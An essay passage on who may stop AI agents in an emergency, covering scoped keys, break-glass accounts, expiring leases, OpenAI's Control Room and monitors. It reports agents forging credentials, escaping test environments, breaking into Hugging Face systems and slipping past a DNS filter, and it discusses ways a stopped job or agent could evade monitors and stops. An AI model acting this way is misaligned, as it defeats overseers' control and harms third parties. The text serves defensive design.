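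A revocation also takes time to spread. Under AULA, an outside party that has not heard of the revocation may rely on the credential until it expires, so a ten-minute credential could be accepted for at most ten minutes after it is revoked. AgentCap shortens this period by checking every link for revocation each time an agent uses a token, without reusing earlier results. But a cell that has lost contact with the revocation service must then either refuse legitimate work or trust old information.

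AULA's contracts may contain notice and remedy periods, which the system enforces before a revocation takes effect. That may be fair to a supplier in a commercial dispute, but if an agent is sending out customer data, a 24-hour remedy period would delay the revocation while the data kept going out. The parties would therefore have to agree in advance on emergency triggers with no remedy period. Blycha and colleagues list a threat model and empirical validation among their open questions, so the design is still a proposal.

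### Stops of different sizes

Commercial products already offer some of this precision, according to the companies that sell them. MuleSoft says that on most platforms an operator can stop a misbehaving agent only by shutting down the environment it runs in, which takes healthy agents offline too. Its Agent Kill Switch has four scopes, and the company recommends stopping a request if a single call went wrong, a session if one conversation went wrong, an agent if the fault is systemic, and a customer's whole account only in a "break-glass moment".

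According to MuleSoft, stopping an agent blocks its traffic at every gateway to the AI models, and neighbouring agents stop accepting its requests. MuleSoft says a restore command then returns the agent to its exact earlier state, so a false alarm delays work by seconds. That estimate seems optimistic, because somebody first has to establish that the alarm was false. Restoring the agent's state also cannot reopen an auction that closed during the stop.

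JetStream Security ties its kill switch more directly to ownership. Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents* (2026) reports the company's claim that it maps each agent's access rights and traces every action to a responsible owner. The switch can then revoke one agent's rights and leave the others running. JetStream says its stops are reversible and its log shows who stopped an agent and why.

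Both descriptions come from sellers and cite no independent test. A customer must also decide who may use each scope of stop. Under the caller-scoped view, a natural division would let any engineer on a team stop a request or a session of that team's agents, the engineer on duty stop the agents themselves, and very few people stop the account. The larger scopes, which a fast-moving incident is most likely to need, would then be available to the fewest people.

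### When an incident crosses team boundaries

The main objection to caller-scoped keys is that a single incident can involve agents owned by several teams. Suppose an attacker hides instructions in a document. The claims team's agent reads it and passes a false request to the payments team's agent, which asks an agent in the records department for customer data. Each team can stop only its own agent, and the data may keep flowing if even one is left running. If each of the three owners answers a page within 15 minutes with probability 0.8, independently of the others, the chance that all three respond in time is about 0.51. With six teams, it falls to 0.26.

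Defenders of narrow scopes can reply that a scope can follow the task rather than the team. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular, quoted by IT Brew, favours giving each agent permissions specific to its task. DelegateGuard attaches a purpose to every grant. In its example, an agent that summarises contracts gives a formatting agent a narrower grant under the same purpose. A stop could also target that purpose, so that whoever started the contract work could halt everything done under it, whichever team runs the agents. Similarly, *Overlaying Governance* (2026) lets scope follow the relation between parent and child agents.

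*Agent-ZTA* (2026) adds a way to restrict agents without revoking anything, by separating the authority an agent has received from the part it may currently use. Trouble in a parent agent can reduce what its sub-agents may do, and trouble in a sub-agent can prompt a review of the parent's work. In the example, suspicious behaviour by the records agent could lead to a restriction on the claims agent that began the chain.

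Task scopes answer much of the objection, but only if the task's label survives every hand-over. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that each hand-over may compress, transform or lose the context. If the payments agent opens a fresh request without the label, a stop aimed at the task will miss the records agent, and the responder will again hold a valid key that lacks the authority to stop that agent. The surrounding software should attach the label, because a manipulated agent cannot be trusted to do so. Every cell must also be able to interpret the label. If an agent serves several tasks at once, suspending it to stop one task interrupts the others, unless the operator can stop only the session concerned.

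A stop token's scope can also grow as investigators learn how far an incident extends. Birgisson and colleagues describe macaroons, tokens that can require fresh proof from another service. A stop token built this way could require proof from the company's incident register that the target belongs to an open incident, so the same token would reach more systems as investigators added them to the register. But this requirement can only narrow the token's authority, so the token must cover all those systems from the outset. Somebody would have to hold a credential with power over other teams' agents before the incident began, which caller-scoped keys are supposed to avoid.

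## The view that an incident needs one key that reaches every cell

Supporters of a broad emergency key would create an incident key, which has authority over every cell during a declared emergency, and give it to an incident commander, who directs the response. The commander may know very little about any particular agent, but supporters argue that this matters less than it seems, because the first task is to end the harm and the owners can work out later which of their systems contributed to it.

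Responders usually know little at the start of an incident. An alert may name one agent in one cell when the real cause is a stolen credential that agents in nine other cells use. With caller-scoped keys, responders have to work out which teams are affected before they can ask anyone to act, and they may get it wrong. An order to suspend every agent workload in every cell doesn't depend on knowing which teams are affected. Such an order might also have reached the checkpoint that OpenAI overlooked until July 29, if the company knew about the cell where the checkpoint ran.

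Waiting for owners also takes longer as their number grows. Suppose an emergency needs stops from 20 teams, and each team takes 10 minutes on average to respond, independently of the others, with waiting times that follow an exponential distribution (many quick answers and a few very slow ones). The stop is complete only when the slowest team acts. The average time until then is

$$10\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1{20}\right)\approx 36\text{ minutes}.$$

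A commander who is no quicker than the average owner takes 10.

A single key is also easier to maintain. If 20 teams each have their own key and run agents in all 40 cells, somebody has to maintain 800 permissions. At an error rate of one in a hundred, about eight will be wrong. One incident key needs 40 permissions, with an expected 0.4 errors, and a single drill can test them all. But an engineer still has to add the key to every cell's rules. If the old template that caused the three refusals in the earlier example also predates the incident key, the commander's order will fail in the same cells.

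A commander whose key reaches all 40 cells can use it to suspend everything or just one group of agents in one cell. But the commander has to choose which agents to suspend, and knows less than their owners about what depends on each one. An agent that schedules operating theatres looks like any other in a list of workloads unless its owners have marked it in advance.

### The risk of refusing

Emergency permissions are an old problem in computer security. Povey (1999), in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*, argued that security systems guard against the risk of granting access but rarely consider the risk of refusing it. In his example, a user with a critical deadline arrives early and can't print a project proposal because somebody has changed the printer settings. No administrator is around to fix them. Letting the user edit the settings file would normally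 be unacceptable, but in this case refusing means the user misses the deadline.

Povey calls such an action questionable. It falls between legitimate actions, which the rules allow, and dangerous ones, which the system must always block. He proposes to let users take questionable actions without asking and have an administrator judge those actions afterwards, an approach he calls optimistic access control. It requires the system to identify the user, keep a log that nobody can rewrite, and have a way to reverse the action. Users must also be mostly trustworthy and rarely need exceptions. He thinks this approach may suit time-critical work such as health care, but he would keep stricter controls for accounting systems, where the risk of fraud outweighs the convenience.

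*Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control* (Peisert and Bishop, 2010) makes the same point about refusals, comparing too little access to a denial-of-service attack on people trying to do their jobs. The comparison understates the harm when a responder can't stop a runaway agent.

Suspending an agent and saving its state seems to meet Povey's condition of reversibility. But he concedes that a reversal can be incomplete, because another program may read or change the data before the administrator undoes the action. Resuming a suspended agent can also fail to undo every effect of stopping it, as with the auction that closes while an agent is stopped.

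US law already requires hospitals and other organisations that hold electronic health information to have procedures for obtaining the information they need in an emergency. eCFR's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards*, part of the federal health-privacy rule, sets this requirement. It also requires a unique name or number for each user and some means to record and examine activity, but leaves the method to the organisation. The section has no comparable provision for an emergency in which someone has to shut a system off, since the rule is about access to records.

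Brucker and Petritsch (2009), in *Extending Access Control Models with Break-glass*, built emergency access into the permission rules themselves. They say that one policy refines another if it is at least as restrictive, and write this as $p\sqsubseteq p'$. With $p_{\text{reg}}$ as the regular policy, the emergency policies are

$$L=\{\,p : p_{\text{reg}}\sqsubseteq p,\; p\neq p_{\text{reg}}\,\}.$$

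Each policy in $L$ is a level that an authorised person can switch on or off. A request succeeds if the regular policy or any active level allows it. Switching on a level can therefore add permissions but can't remove any, and administrators don't have to prove this separately for each new level.

For an emergency stop, the regular policy might let the engineer on duty suspend research agents. Level 1 would let the commander suspend any agent, and level 2 would also let the commander cut the network. The software checks each request against the regular policy first and then against the active level closest to it, so the log records how much emergency authority the request needed.

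### The life of an incident key

According to Brucker and Petritsch, the term "break-glass" comes from fire alarms behind a glass cover. They say administrators usually create emergency accounts in advance, distribute them so people can reach them in time, monitor their use and clean up afterwards. Microsoft gives more detailed advice for Entra ID, its service for managing sign-ins and permissions. The emergency accounts there hold the powerful Global Administrator role, but much of the advice also applies to a key that can only stop things.

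Microsoft recommends having at least two emergency accounts, with their credentials stored in fireproof safes in separate places. Signing in shouldn't involve an employee's phone, which may be out of reach. The accounts should use a different sign-in method from everyday administrator accounts and shouldn't depend on an outside identity provider, which may itself have failed. This advice matters even more if the agents can forge credentials, as OpenAI's did in July. If they compromised the system that issues or checks the incident key, responders could no longer rely on the key.

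Someone has to declare the emergency. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) reports that there are no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident, in which human oversight fails to constrain an AI system, should trigger an emergency response. It urges developers to write and practise escalation protocols. In Brucker and Petritsch's design, a declaration can have a technical effect, because an emergency level grants nothing until someone activates it, and a separate policy lists who may do so. If one person can activate the level and another holds the key, a thief who steals the key can't use it until the level is activated. If the commander can both activate the level and use the key, the declaration mainly creates a record.

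A second person may have to agree before the commander gets the key. Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* recommends securing the credentials with dual control, so that no one can retrieve them alone. But approval rules can lock everyone out. Microsoft describes an organisation in which every top administrator role is inactive until somebody approves its activation, and nobody has chosen the approvers. Active administrators become the approvers by default, but there are none, so no one can approve an activation.

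Brucker and Petritsch mention "authority resolution", a technique by Rissanen and colleagues that searches the policy for someone who can approve an override. A company could run this search every night and treat it as a fault if the search finds no one. The right number of approvers depends on how the harm from a stolen key compares with the harm from a delayed stop.

After approval, an issuing service signs a token for this incident. The token would use the fields described earlier to name the commander as the subject and the name shared by all agent cells as the audience. It would allow only "suspend", carry the incident number and expire after an hour.

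**Use.** The cell applies the same six checks as it does to any other stop order. The last is local policy, but not every local rule should block the commander. Microsoft advises administrators to exclude emergency accounts from every rule that could block a sign-in, such as one that demands a company-managed device. Similarly, a freeze on changes during a migration shouldn't hold up the commander's stop order. A hospital's exemption should still apply, because a stop could hurt patients. Owners should sort their local rules into these two kinds before an incident, because the commander won't have time during one to ask why each rule exists.

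Emergency permissions may also impose duties, which Brucker and Petritsch call obligations. The system may have to log the action in detail, or ask the user to confirm it after explaining which normal rule it breaks and what the risks are. If the system can't fulfil an obligation, it refuses access. Povey's prototype, tudo, ends a user's session when its log storage gets too full, so that nobody can escape logging by filling the disk. Both rules make sense for people who want more access, but they would be dangerous for a stop, because an agent able to fill a disk could block its own suspension. A cell should carry out a valid stop even if its log server is down, and keep a short local record until the server returns.

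The system must also keep confirmations to a minimum. Brucker and Petritsch note that a user should have to break the glass only once for a task. A commander who orders four kinds of stop in 40 cells should see one warning that lists the affected services, instead of 160 separate warnings.

The token expires after an hour, but the agents should remain suspended. If a cell treated expiry as the end of the stop, its agents would restart automatically just as responders were beginning to understand the problem. In a long incident, the commander needs to request a new token, which is a natural time to check whether the emergency continues.

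Microsoft suggests an alert whenever anyone signs in to an emergency account. A review team then decides whether the sign-in was a drill, a response to a real emergency or misuse, and checks in the logs that the person did only what the situation called for. Staff change the combinations of the safes regularly and whenever somebody with access leaves. Microsoft also wants staff to test the accounts at least every 90 days and after changes in personnel. A company that opens two cells a month could have six untested ones by the end of that period, so it would also need to test the incident key in each new cell.

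### A master key or a fresh one

Microsoft's emergency accounts are standing keys. Their role is permanently active, and their credentials must not expire or be removed by an automatic clean-up of unused accounts. The token in the steps above exists for only one incident. The two kinds of key differ mainly in what a thief can steal and what has to work during an incident.

| | Standing master key | Key created for each incident |
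|---|---|---|
| Before the incident | A working key lies in a safe. | No working incident key exists. |
| Needed on the day | Somebody who can reach the safe | The issuing service, its records and the approvers |
| If a thief copies it | The thief can use it until somebody replaces it. | The thief can use it until it expires. |
| Name in the log | Often a shared account | The person who requested the key |

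With four incidents a year and one-hour tokens, the second kind of key exists for four hours out of 8,760. The exposure lasts longer than that, however, because the issuing service's own signing key exists all year, and a thief who obtained it could make incident keys at will. Creating a key for each incident therefore moves the permanent secret to a machine that a company may be able to guard more closely than a drawer. It also lets investigators link each key to a named person. Microsoft offers individual emergency accounts as an alternative to shared ones partly for accountability.

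Brucker and Petritsch object to emergency accounts made in advance because they take effort to manage and can be lost or stolen. They also point out that separate emergency accounts make it harder to analyse in advance what the security policy permits. For example, an automatic check of each cell's ordinary roles could report no problem even if the incident key is missing from three cells.

Their alternative, however, needs working software to evaluate the policies and activate the emergency levels. Microsoft's advice is for when that kind of software, or the telephone network that carries its codes, has stopped working. An AI incident may involve both rules that are too narrow, which Brucker and Petritsch mainly address, and a permission system that nobody can get into, which Microsoft mainly addresses.

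A company can issue a fresh key when possible and keep a sealed one in a safe in case the issuing service fails. Suppose the service works in 95 per cent of emergencies and staff can fetch the sealed key in time in 90 per cent. If the failures are independent, both routes fail in 0.5 per cent of emergencies. The failures won't be independent if the safe has an electronic lock on the same network as the issuing service. Microsoft similarly advises companies to keep emergency access to their own servers separate from emergency access to their cloud services.

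### When staff break the glass every day

The best evidence about how people use emergency access comes from hospitals, and it is discouraging. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) analysed the access logs of an electronic patient-record system in central Norway. Staff could temporarily extend their initial permissions themselves through a step called "actualization", which administrators could review afterwards.

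In one month, staff used this exception to open the records of about 54 per cent of 99,352 patients. The log contained more than 295,000 exceptions, and 43 per cent of the 12,258 users made at least one. Those users made an average of about 56 each in the month, or two to three per working day. Rostad and Edsberg concluded that the exceptions were too frequent and widespread to count as exceptions.

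They also found that looking for misuse was impractical because the log was so large and the reasons staff gave were uninformative. At one minute per entry, reading the whole log would take about 4,900 hours, a month's work for some 30 people. If one exception in a thousand was improper, the log would contain about 295 improper ones. A reviewer who checked a random one per cent of entries could expect to see three, probably with the same vague reasons as the rest.

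The figures come from one region and one month, and they don't show that staff were prying. Most of the people who used the exception may have needed the record to treat a patient. The problem was probably that the ordinary permissions didn't match the way hospitals work. But routine use had made the exception useless as a warning, because an unjustified entry looked much like thousands of justified ones.

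Later work supports the general pattern. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use of automated dispensing cabinet for medicines*, a review of research on hospital medicine cabinets, covers an override that lets nurses take a drug before a pharmacist has verified the order. Several studies reported unnecessarily frequent use, and one warned that frequent non-urgent overrides compromise patient safety. Nurses used it too often because they were unsure which overrides the rules allowed and because procedures were inconsistent. One study also suggested that queues at the cabinet encouraged workarounds.

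A 2014–2015 report by Riksrevisjonen, Norway's national audit office, found that health trusts did not systematically control or follow up their employees' access to patient records, and that staff could see health information beyond what their work required. In two of the four trusts it examined, employees had lent each other user names and passwords. Such lending complicates any plan to solve the problem by making exceptions harder to use, because access with a borrowed password is logged under the wrong person's name and not as an exception.

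### Alerts, reviewers and repair

People who favour an incident key answer that these hospitals didn't supervise their override closely enough. They would alert several people every time the key is used, and have somebody other than the commander or the commander's manager review each use. Both measures work only if the key is rarely used. An engineer can read ten alerts a year carefully, but 9,500 a day, the Norwegian average, would go unread.

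The stronger part of their answer is to fix the gaps in ordinary permissions that lead people to use the incident key. Suppose a company's staff used that key 24 times in a year, and 18 of those uses were requests to suspend the same three groups of agents at night because the agents' owners had no one on duty. More alerts would not help much. If the company gave the night engineer a key for those three groups, about six uses of the incident key would remain, and each would again mean that something unusual had happened.

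Researchers have proposed several ways to find such repairs. *Experience-based access management* describes using a system's logs to model the difference between the access it enforces and the access people ought to have by professional and legal standards. Sampemane, a Google engineer, suggests in the talk *Access management via audit* (2018) observing what people access, including in emergencies, to infer what the policy should have been. Rostad, in her doctoral thesis *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), recommends fitting access rules to the process of care, which she describes as dynamic and often unpredictable.

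If engineers have come to use the incident key out of habit, a program that turns every frequent exception in the logs into a permanent permission will slowly over-authorise the ordinary keys. Someone who understands the work has to decide which uses were reasonable. A low count also needs interpretation, because it may mean that the ordinary permissions are good or that nobody knows where the incident key is kept.

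### Opening access and closing it

Hospital staff break the glass to gain access, whereas a commander uses a stop key to take access away from agents. Brucker and Petritsch allow for this second case with another set of emergency policies, each stricter than the regular one:

$$L_{\text{deny}}=\{\,p : p\sqsubseteq p_{\text{reg}},\; p\neq p_{\text{reg}}\,\}.$$

With these policies, a request succeeds only if the regular policy allows it and no active emergency policy denies it. One level could forbid agents to send data outside the company, and a stricter one could forbid them to use any tool. The commander would activate a level, and each cell that consults the policy would refuse the agents' next requests. When the commander switches the level off, only the regular policy applies, as before. A level affects an agent only when the agent makes a request, so a script already running may continue,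 as it may when an operator stops only the model's output.

Someone still needs permission to activate the level. A stop therefore widens the responder's authority while it narrows the agents', and the hospital evidence is mainly about the responder's authority. The comparison with hospitals is fairly reassuring for a key that can only issue a stop. Hospital staff open patient records all day, so poorly set permissions make them use the exception every few hours, but few engineers have an everyday reason to halt 40 cells. If the same key can also restart services or change settings, it will be useful for ordinary work, and the Norwegian experience becomes a much better guide.

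Misuse of a stop is also easier to notice than misuse of a medical record. A patient may never learn that a neighbour looked at their diagnosis, and an administrator can't make the neighbour forget it. A wrongful stop brings complaints within minutes, and the company can usually restart the agents, though customers may lose an afternoon's work first. Under Povey's test of reversibility, it is therefore easier to justify acting first and judging later when suspending an agent than when reading a medical record. This favours a light approval step for stops, with most of the scrutiny afterwards.

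Other lessons from hospitals don't go far enough for an emergency stop. A doctor's override only has to open the record of the patient being treated, but a commander who reaches 37 cells out of 40 may have achieved very little. Microsoft tests an emergency account by signing in and performing an administrative task. That isn't enough for an incident key, because it wouldn't show whether the key works in cells where nobody tried it.

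Restarting the agents is much closer to what hospitals do, because it gives access back. A mistaken restart can release data that nobody can get back, and teams with deadlines will press for a restart every day. The case for requiring prior approval, a named requester and a reason that a reviewer can check is therefore strongest for the order to resume. An incident key that can also issue that order needs these stricter controls every time it is used.

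## The view that monitors and expiring permissions should do the stopping

An incident commander whose key covers every cell still has to notice the alarm, work out what it means and decide to act. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got past a weak filter on DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and used it to consult an outside chatbot. A monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The company had expected the training run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and staff were confused about whether to stop it. Somebody ended it by hand two and a half hours later, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*.

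People who want software to do the stopping would have monitors order most stops, because monitors can read an agent's actions at any hour and respond in seconds. They would also have a central service give each cell permission to run for a short time and stop renewing it in an emergency. Each cell would then halt when its permission expired, even if no command could reach it.

### Permission that runs out

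Engineers call such a permission a lease. The dead-man's control on a train works the same way, applying the brakes if the driver lets go.

Suppose each permission lasts for a time $L$. If the service stops granting renewals at time $T$, no cell can hold a permission that lasts beyond $T+L$, so every cell that obeys the rule to halt when its permission expires has halted by then. Each cell has to count the elapsed seconds itself, because an intruder could set back a time-of-day clock.

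A cell would normally request a new permission well before its current one expires, so that one lost message doesn't halt it. If $L$ is 60 seconds and each cell sends a request every 20, a cell that can reach the service receives a refusal within 20 seconds and can stop at once. A cell that has lost contact with the service stops when its last permission expires, 40 to 60 seconds after the break. Healthy cells can also keep running through a service outage of up to 40 seconds. Shortening $L$ makes the stop faster but leaves less time to repair the service before everything halts.

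A stop command works in a cell only if it arrives and the cell's rules allow the sender's key to give it. Withholding a renewal requires neither, so with expiring permissions, the three cells that refused the engineer's order in the earlier example would have stopped along with the rest. The engineer would need permission only to tell the renewal service to stop renewing, and without it would get an immediate refusal from that service alone.

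People would also find mistakes in the permissions to run sooner. A cell that can't get permission doesn't start, and its owners notice the same morning. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that people quickly notice a mistaken refusal, and that does hold for a permission that every cell needs every minute.

The fault that can still go unnoticed is a cell that never checks its permission. If each of 40 cells enforces the rule with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the chance that all of them do is about 0.67, the same as for stop permissions. Expiring permissions are therefore an improvement only if a company finds it easier to install the check everywhere than to keep 40 lists of authorised keys correct. It probably is easier, because every cell can run the same checking code, while the lists name people and roles that change. The service also records which cells request renewal, so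 engineers can compare that record with the inventory and look for missing cells.

In exchange, the company depends on one service. If that service works 99.9 per cent of the time, it is down for almost nine hours a year, and any outage longer than the safety margin stops every cell.

### A job, an engine and a central service

OpenAI's *Control Room*, posted on November 9, 2026, introduces a system of the same name that applies this idea to the company's research. The system connects every research workload that runs a model, including training, evaluations and data processing.

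ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) describes how a service called Control Room stops a job. When a researcher starts a job, its code registers with Control Room and receives an identifier, which it attaches to every request for model output. Each request goes to an inference engine, the model running on its processors. Before producing any output, the engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If a person or a monitoring system has instructed Control Room to stop the job, it denies permission and the engine rejects the request.

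A job may use several models on different engines, and one engine may serve several jobs. Because the stop applies to the job's identifier, it stops the job on every engine without affecting other jobs. A responder no longer needs to find out where the job is running, which was the hardest part of applying a stop command.

The identifier is weaker proof of who sent a request than a signature, though. If an engine accepted any active identifier, a stopped job's code could continue by sending another job's identifier. The code might also register again and get a new one. An operator can prevent the first by binding each identifier to credentials that only that job holds, and the second by refusing new registrations from the same source until the investigation ends. ETV Bharat's account doesn't cover either case.

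Registration also controls which jobs may start. A job in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety case. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, describes safety cases as structured, evidence-based arguments about risk. It treats the rigour of aviation or nuclear power as a goal, so an approved case may be less thorough than one in those industries.

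OpenAI put the check in the engines because researchers write and run the code for their own jobs, and that code changes often. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that the company considers such code unsuitable for critical protections, while the inference layer has a few uniform code paths. A badly written experiment therefore can't disable its own stop by accident.

### Thirty-five seconds

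According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new kill switch can stop 'rogue' AI models in 35 seconds*, OpenAI says a job can make progress for at most 35 seconds after Control Room receives an order to stop it. The delay comes from a cache, which stores recent answers so that the service doesn't have to handle every request afresh. If the cache stores a "yes" at 14:02:00 and somebody stops the job five seconds later, the engine may keep accepting the job's requests until that answer expires. The cached answer is in effect an expiring permission, and 35 seconds is the upper limit on $L$.

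A 35-second delay is short for a person but fairly long for a large group of agents. If 1,000 agents each request output every five seconds, they can make 7,000 more requests before the stop takes full effect. OpenAI says it is working to eliminate the delay. Engines could check with the service on every request, but this would greatly increase its load. Alternatively, the company could send engines a message that deletes the cached answer as soon as somebody stops the job. If it also kept the expiry, a lost message would delay the stop by 35 seconds instead of leaving the job running.

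### When the service itself goes down

Control Room fails closed, so if an error stops it or somebody disables it, the engines refuse all requests until it returns. Diario TI and The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* both report that on November 9 this rule already applied to all research jobs with frontier models, and that OpenAI expected to extend it to its other research within days.

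Failing closed means an intruder can't free the agents by taking the service offline. It also lets anyone who can switch off Control Room halt all the research it covers, even if the company has never listed that person as an incident key holder. A review of who can stop what should therefore include the service's administrators.

The rule gives no protection if the service is running but an intruder has changed its answers. A Control Room that approved every request would look healthy, and nothing would cause the engines to refuse. This risk deserves attention because the agents in OpenAI's July incident forged an administrator's credential. The service needs stronger isolation than the jobs it controls, and engineers should regularly stop a harmless test job to confirm that the engines refuse it.

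Recovery from an outage can cause further problems. OpenAI describes a disruption, unrelated to Control Room, that affected several of its text and code models for about 30 minutes. It began after a protective circuit breaker had paused some scheduling while automated systems kept queueing changes based on outdated information. When the breaker released, the changes all took effect at once and removed several inference engines from service. When a fail-closed service comes back, every halted job may likewise try to resume at the same moment. An operator should restart the jobs in groups and make sure that the service still has its record of which jobs it had stopped before the outage.

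### Engines outside the system

Somebody can still start an engine without the check. OpenAI therefore has AI agents and ordinary programs continuously sweep for engines launched without Control Room or with the connection to it switched off, whether by accident or on purpose. Diario TI doesn't report how long a sweep takes or whether one has found anything. If a full sweep took an hour, an unregistered engine started at a random moment would run for about half an hour on average before being found, assuming the sweep never missed one.

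A check built into the processor would be harder to leave out. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that need a renewable licence to operate. The licence is an expiring permission applied to the chip instead of the cell, and whoever issues it can stop the chip by declining to renew it.

The proposal suits slower problems than the one Control Room addresses. A chip in a data centre with poor connections might need a licence that lasts 30 days. Refusing to renew it would eventually stop an operator who had lost the right to use the chip, but it wouldn't stop an agent copying customer data tonight. A licence also applies to the whole chip, so letting it lapse would halt every job on it.

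TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'* reports that Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, called for real-time hardware kill switches in 2025. The system OpenAI announced a year later makes its check in the inference layer, which is much easier to change than chips already in use, but also easier for an insider to bypass.

### What continues after the stop

The 35 seconds begin when Control Room receives the order, so they don't include the time spent detecting a problem and deciding what to do, which is likely to be much longer. In the September case, 35 seconds would have been about 0.4 per cent of the two and a half hours that passed before somebody ended the run. Diario TI notes that OpenAI's post doesn't explicitly link Control Room to that episode.

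Detection can also be slow. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI checks its frontier training runs at the end of each agent turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to save space. The company is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. An agent could therefore do a lot during a long turn before any monitor reviewed it.

Control Room also performs only one of the four kinds of stop described earlier. It cuts off the model's output, but the job's own code may keep running, and the stop doesn't undo earlier actions. For the other three kinds, responders still need permission in each place, so a missing permission can prevent the stop.

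The system covers only research. According to Raj, OpenAI says that the infrastructure serving its customers is more centralised and already has ways to take models down, but Diario TI points out that the company does not say how long this takes. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that OpenAI has not disclosed any independent test results, how often it has used the system or how many false alerts led to a stop. The design looks sound, but the only support for the claim that it works within 35 seconds under heavy load is OpenAI's own statement.

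### The monitor is a caller too

Control Room reduces many decisions about authority to a single decision about whose orders the service should accept. Published accounts give little detail on this. ETV Bharat refers to "a person or monitoring system" and CIOL to a researcher or monitoring system, but neither specifies which people may give the order, whether a researcher may stop a colleague's job, or whether anyone else must agree. Control Room could be used under any of the views discussed so far. It would be an open stop button if every employee could mark any job as stopped, and it would enforce caller-scoped keys if researchers could mark only their own jobs.

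All of OpenAI's reinforcement-learning jobs with frontier models run alongside a monitor, which is itself a model. Depending on the severity of a problem, the monitoring system can send Control Room a command to stop the job. The operator therefore has to decide which actions the system may command and on which targets, as it would for an engineer.

| | One job | Every job using the same model |
|---|---|---|
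| Pause | The job's own monitor, on a severe alert | A rule that combines alerts from several monitors, or the incident commander |
| Terminate | A person, after looking at the evidence | The incident commander, with a second approver |

This division is one reasonable choice, not OpenAI's published policy. It gives a single monitor the least power that is still useful, partly because a monitor reads text written by the agent it watches, and the agent could write something designed to set off an alert. If the monitor could halt all of the company's research, one agent could cause a company-wide outage this way. Limiting the monitor to pausing that agent's job confines the effect to that job.

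Narrow authority leaves a gap when the same fault appears in many jobs. Suppose 40 jobs use one model, and three of their monitors raise severe alerts within ten minutes. A rule could then pause all 40 and page the commander. This quorum of monitors works best if they don't all share one weakness, because three copies of the same monitor reading the same misleading text could easily make the same mistake.

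A monitor can also be under-authorised. It may detect the problem but send an order that Control Room refuses, or it may have no connection to Control Room. Diario TI doesn't explain why the September run failed to stop automatically. A missing permission, a missing connection or a severity threshold set too high would each have produced the same result, so a company should test the whole path from alert to refused request.

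The fail-closed rule, as described, also does not cover the monitors. According to OpenAI, the July incident began in evaluations where its monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active. Control Room would presumably have kept approving those jobs, because it approves a job until it receives a stop order. In August, OpenAI extended its monitoring requirement to all use of its Astra model with tools. Control Room could enforce this requirement by approving a job only if it had received a recent signal from the job's monitor. A crashed monitor would then stop the job, which is safer but gives the company another component whose failure can halt its research.

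### False alarms

Critics object that monitors will stop a lot of harmless work. Dangerous behaviour is rare, so even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms. Suppose a company runs 10,000 jobs a day and two are dangerous. A monitor that catches 95 per cent of dangerous jobs and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of harmless ones will flag about 52 jobs a day, about 50 of them harmless. If it stops every flagged job, researchers will lose work every day and soon push for exemptions, much as hospital staff came to treat an emergency override as routine.

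One reply is to recheck an alert before acting on it. NDTV Profit describes four layers in OpenAI's system. The first looks for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity and is designed to miss less, even if that means some false alarms. A random 5 per cent of the activity it doesn't flag also goes to the second layer, where a reviewing model reads the agent's recent reasoning and actions. An investigating agent then reconstructs what happened, and for sensitive work a further automated investigation compares the transcript with network records before anyone is alerted. Frontier training runs go straight to the reviewing model.

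Investigating alerts removes false alarms but also dismisses some real ones. If an investigator in the example dismissed 96 per cent of the false alarms and 10 per cent of the real ones, fewer than four alerts a day would remain and nearly half would be real. Dangerous jobs would escape about twice a week instead of about once every ten days. The agent may also still be running during the investigation.

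Defenders of monitors can give a better reply, that the monitor should pause the work first and leave the investigation until afterwards. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that does this. The company built it after a model trained for long tasks took unwanted actions in limited internal use. The monitor reviews the whole course of the work for signs that the model is bypassing a limit, and it can pause the session and alert the user. If the user finds the alarm was false, the work continues. In the example, 52 pauses of ten minutes each would take up less than nine hours of a possible 240,000 hours of running time.

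Some false pauses cost much more than the average. A ten-minute pause in a training run that occupies thousands of processors leaves all of them idle, so it costs far more than the same pause in a small evaluation. The user who decides whether to continue also usually wants the task finished. Letting that user decide is acceptable for a minor alert in one session. After a severe alert, it would be safer for a responder outside the team to approve the restart, under a rule like OpenAI's 30-minute limit for showing that an alert is false.

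If a monitor misses the danger, it never sends an order, and the service keeps approving the job. OpenAI's claim that its current monitors would have caught the July incident early is based on a replay, in which they raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first left their test environment. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the test itself, on an incident it had already studied closely. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published nine days after the Control Room post, lists monitoring alongside sandboxing and safeguards that block actions. Sandboxing and these safeguards can still contain an agent that no monitor has flagged.

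## The view that governments should be able to order a stop

So far, the company running an AI system has decided whose stop orders count, whether they come from an employee, a commander or a monitor. Supporters of a government power to order a stop object that developers have reasons to delay, since halting a model costs them revenue at once and may send their customers to a competitor. They add that outsiders bear much of the harm. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face.

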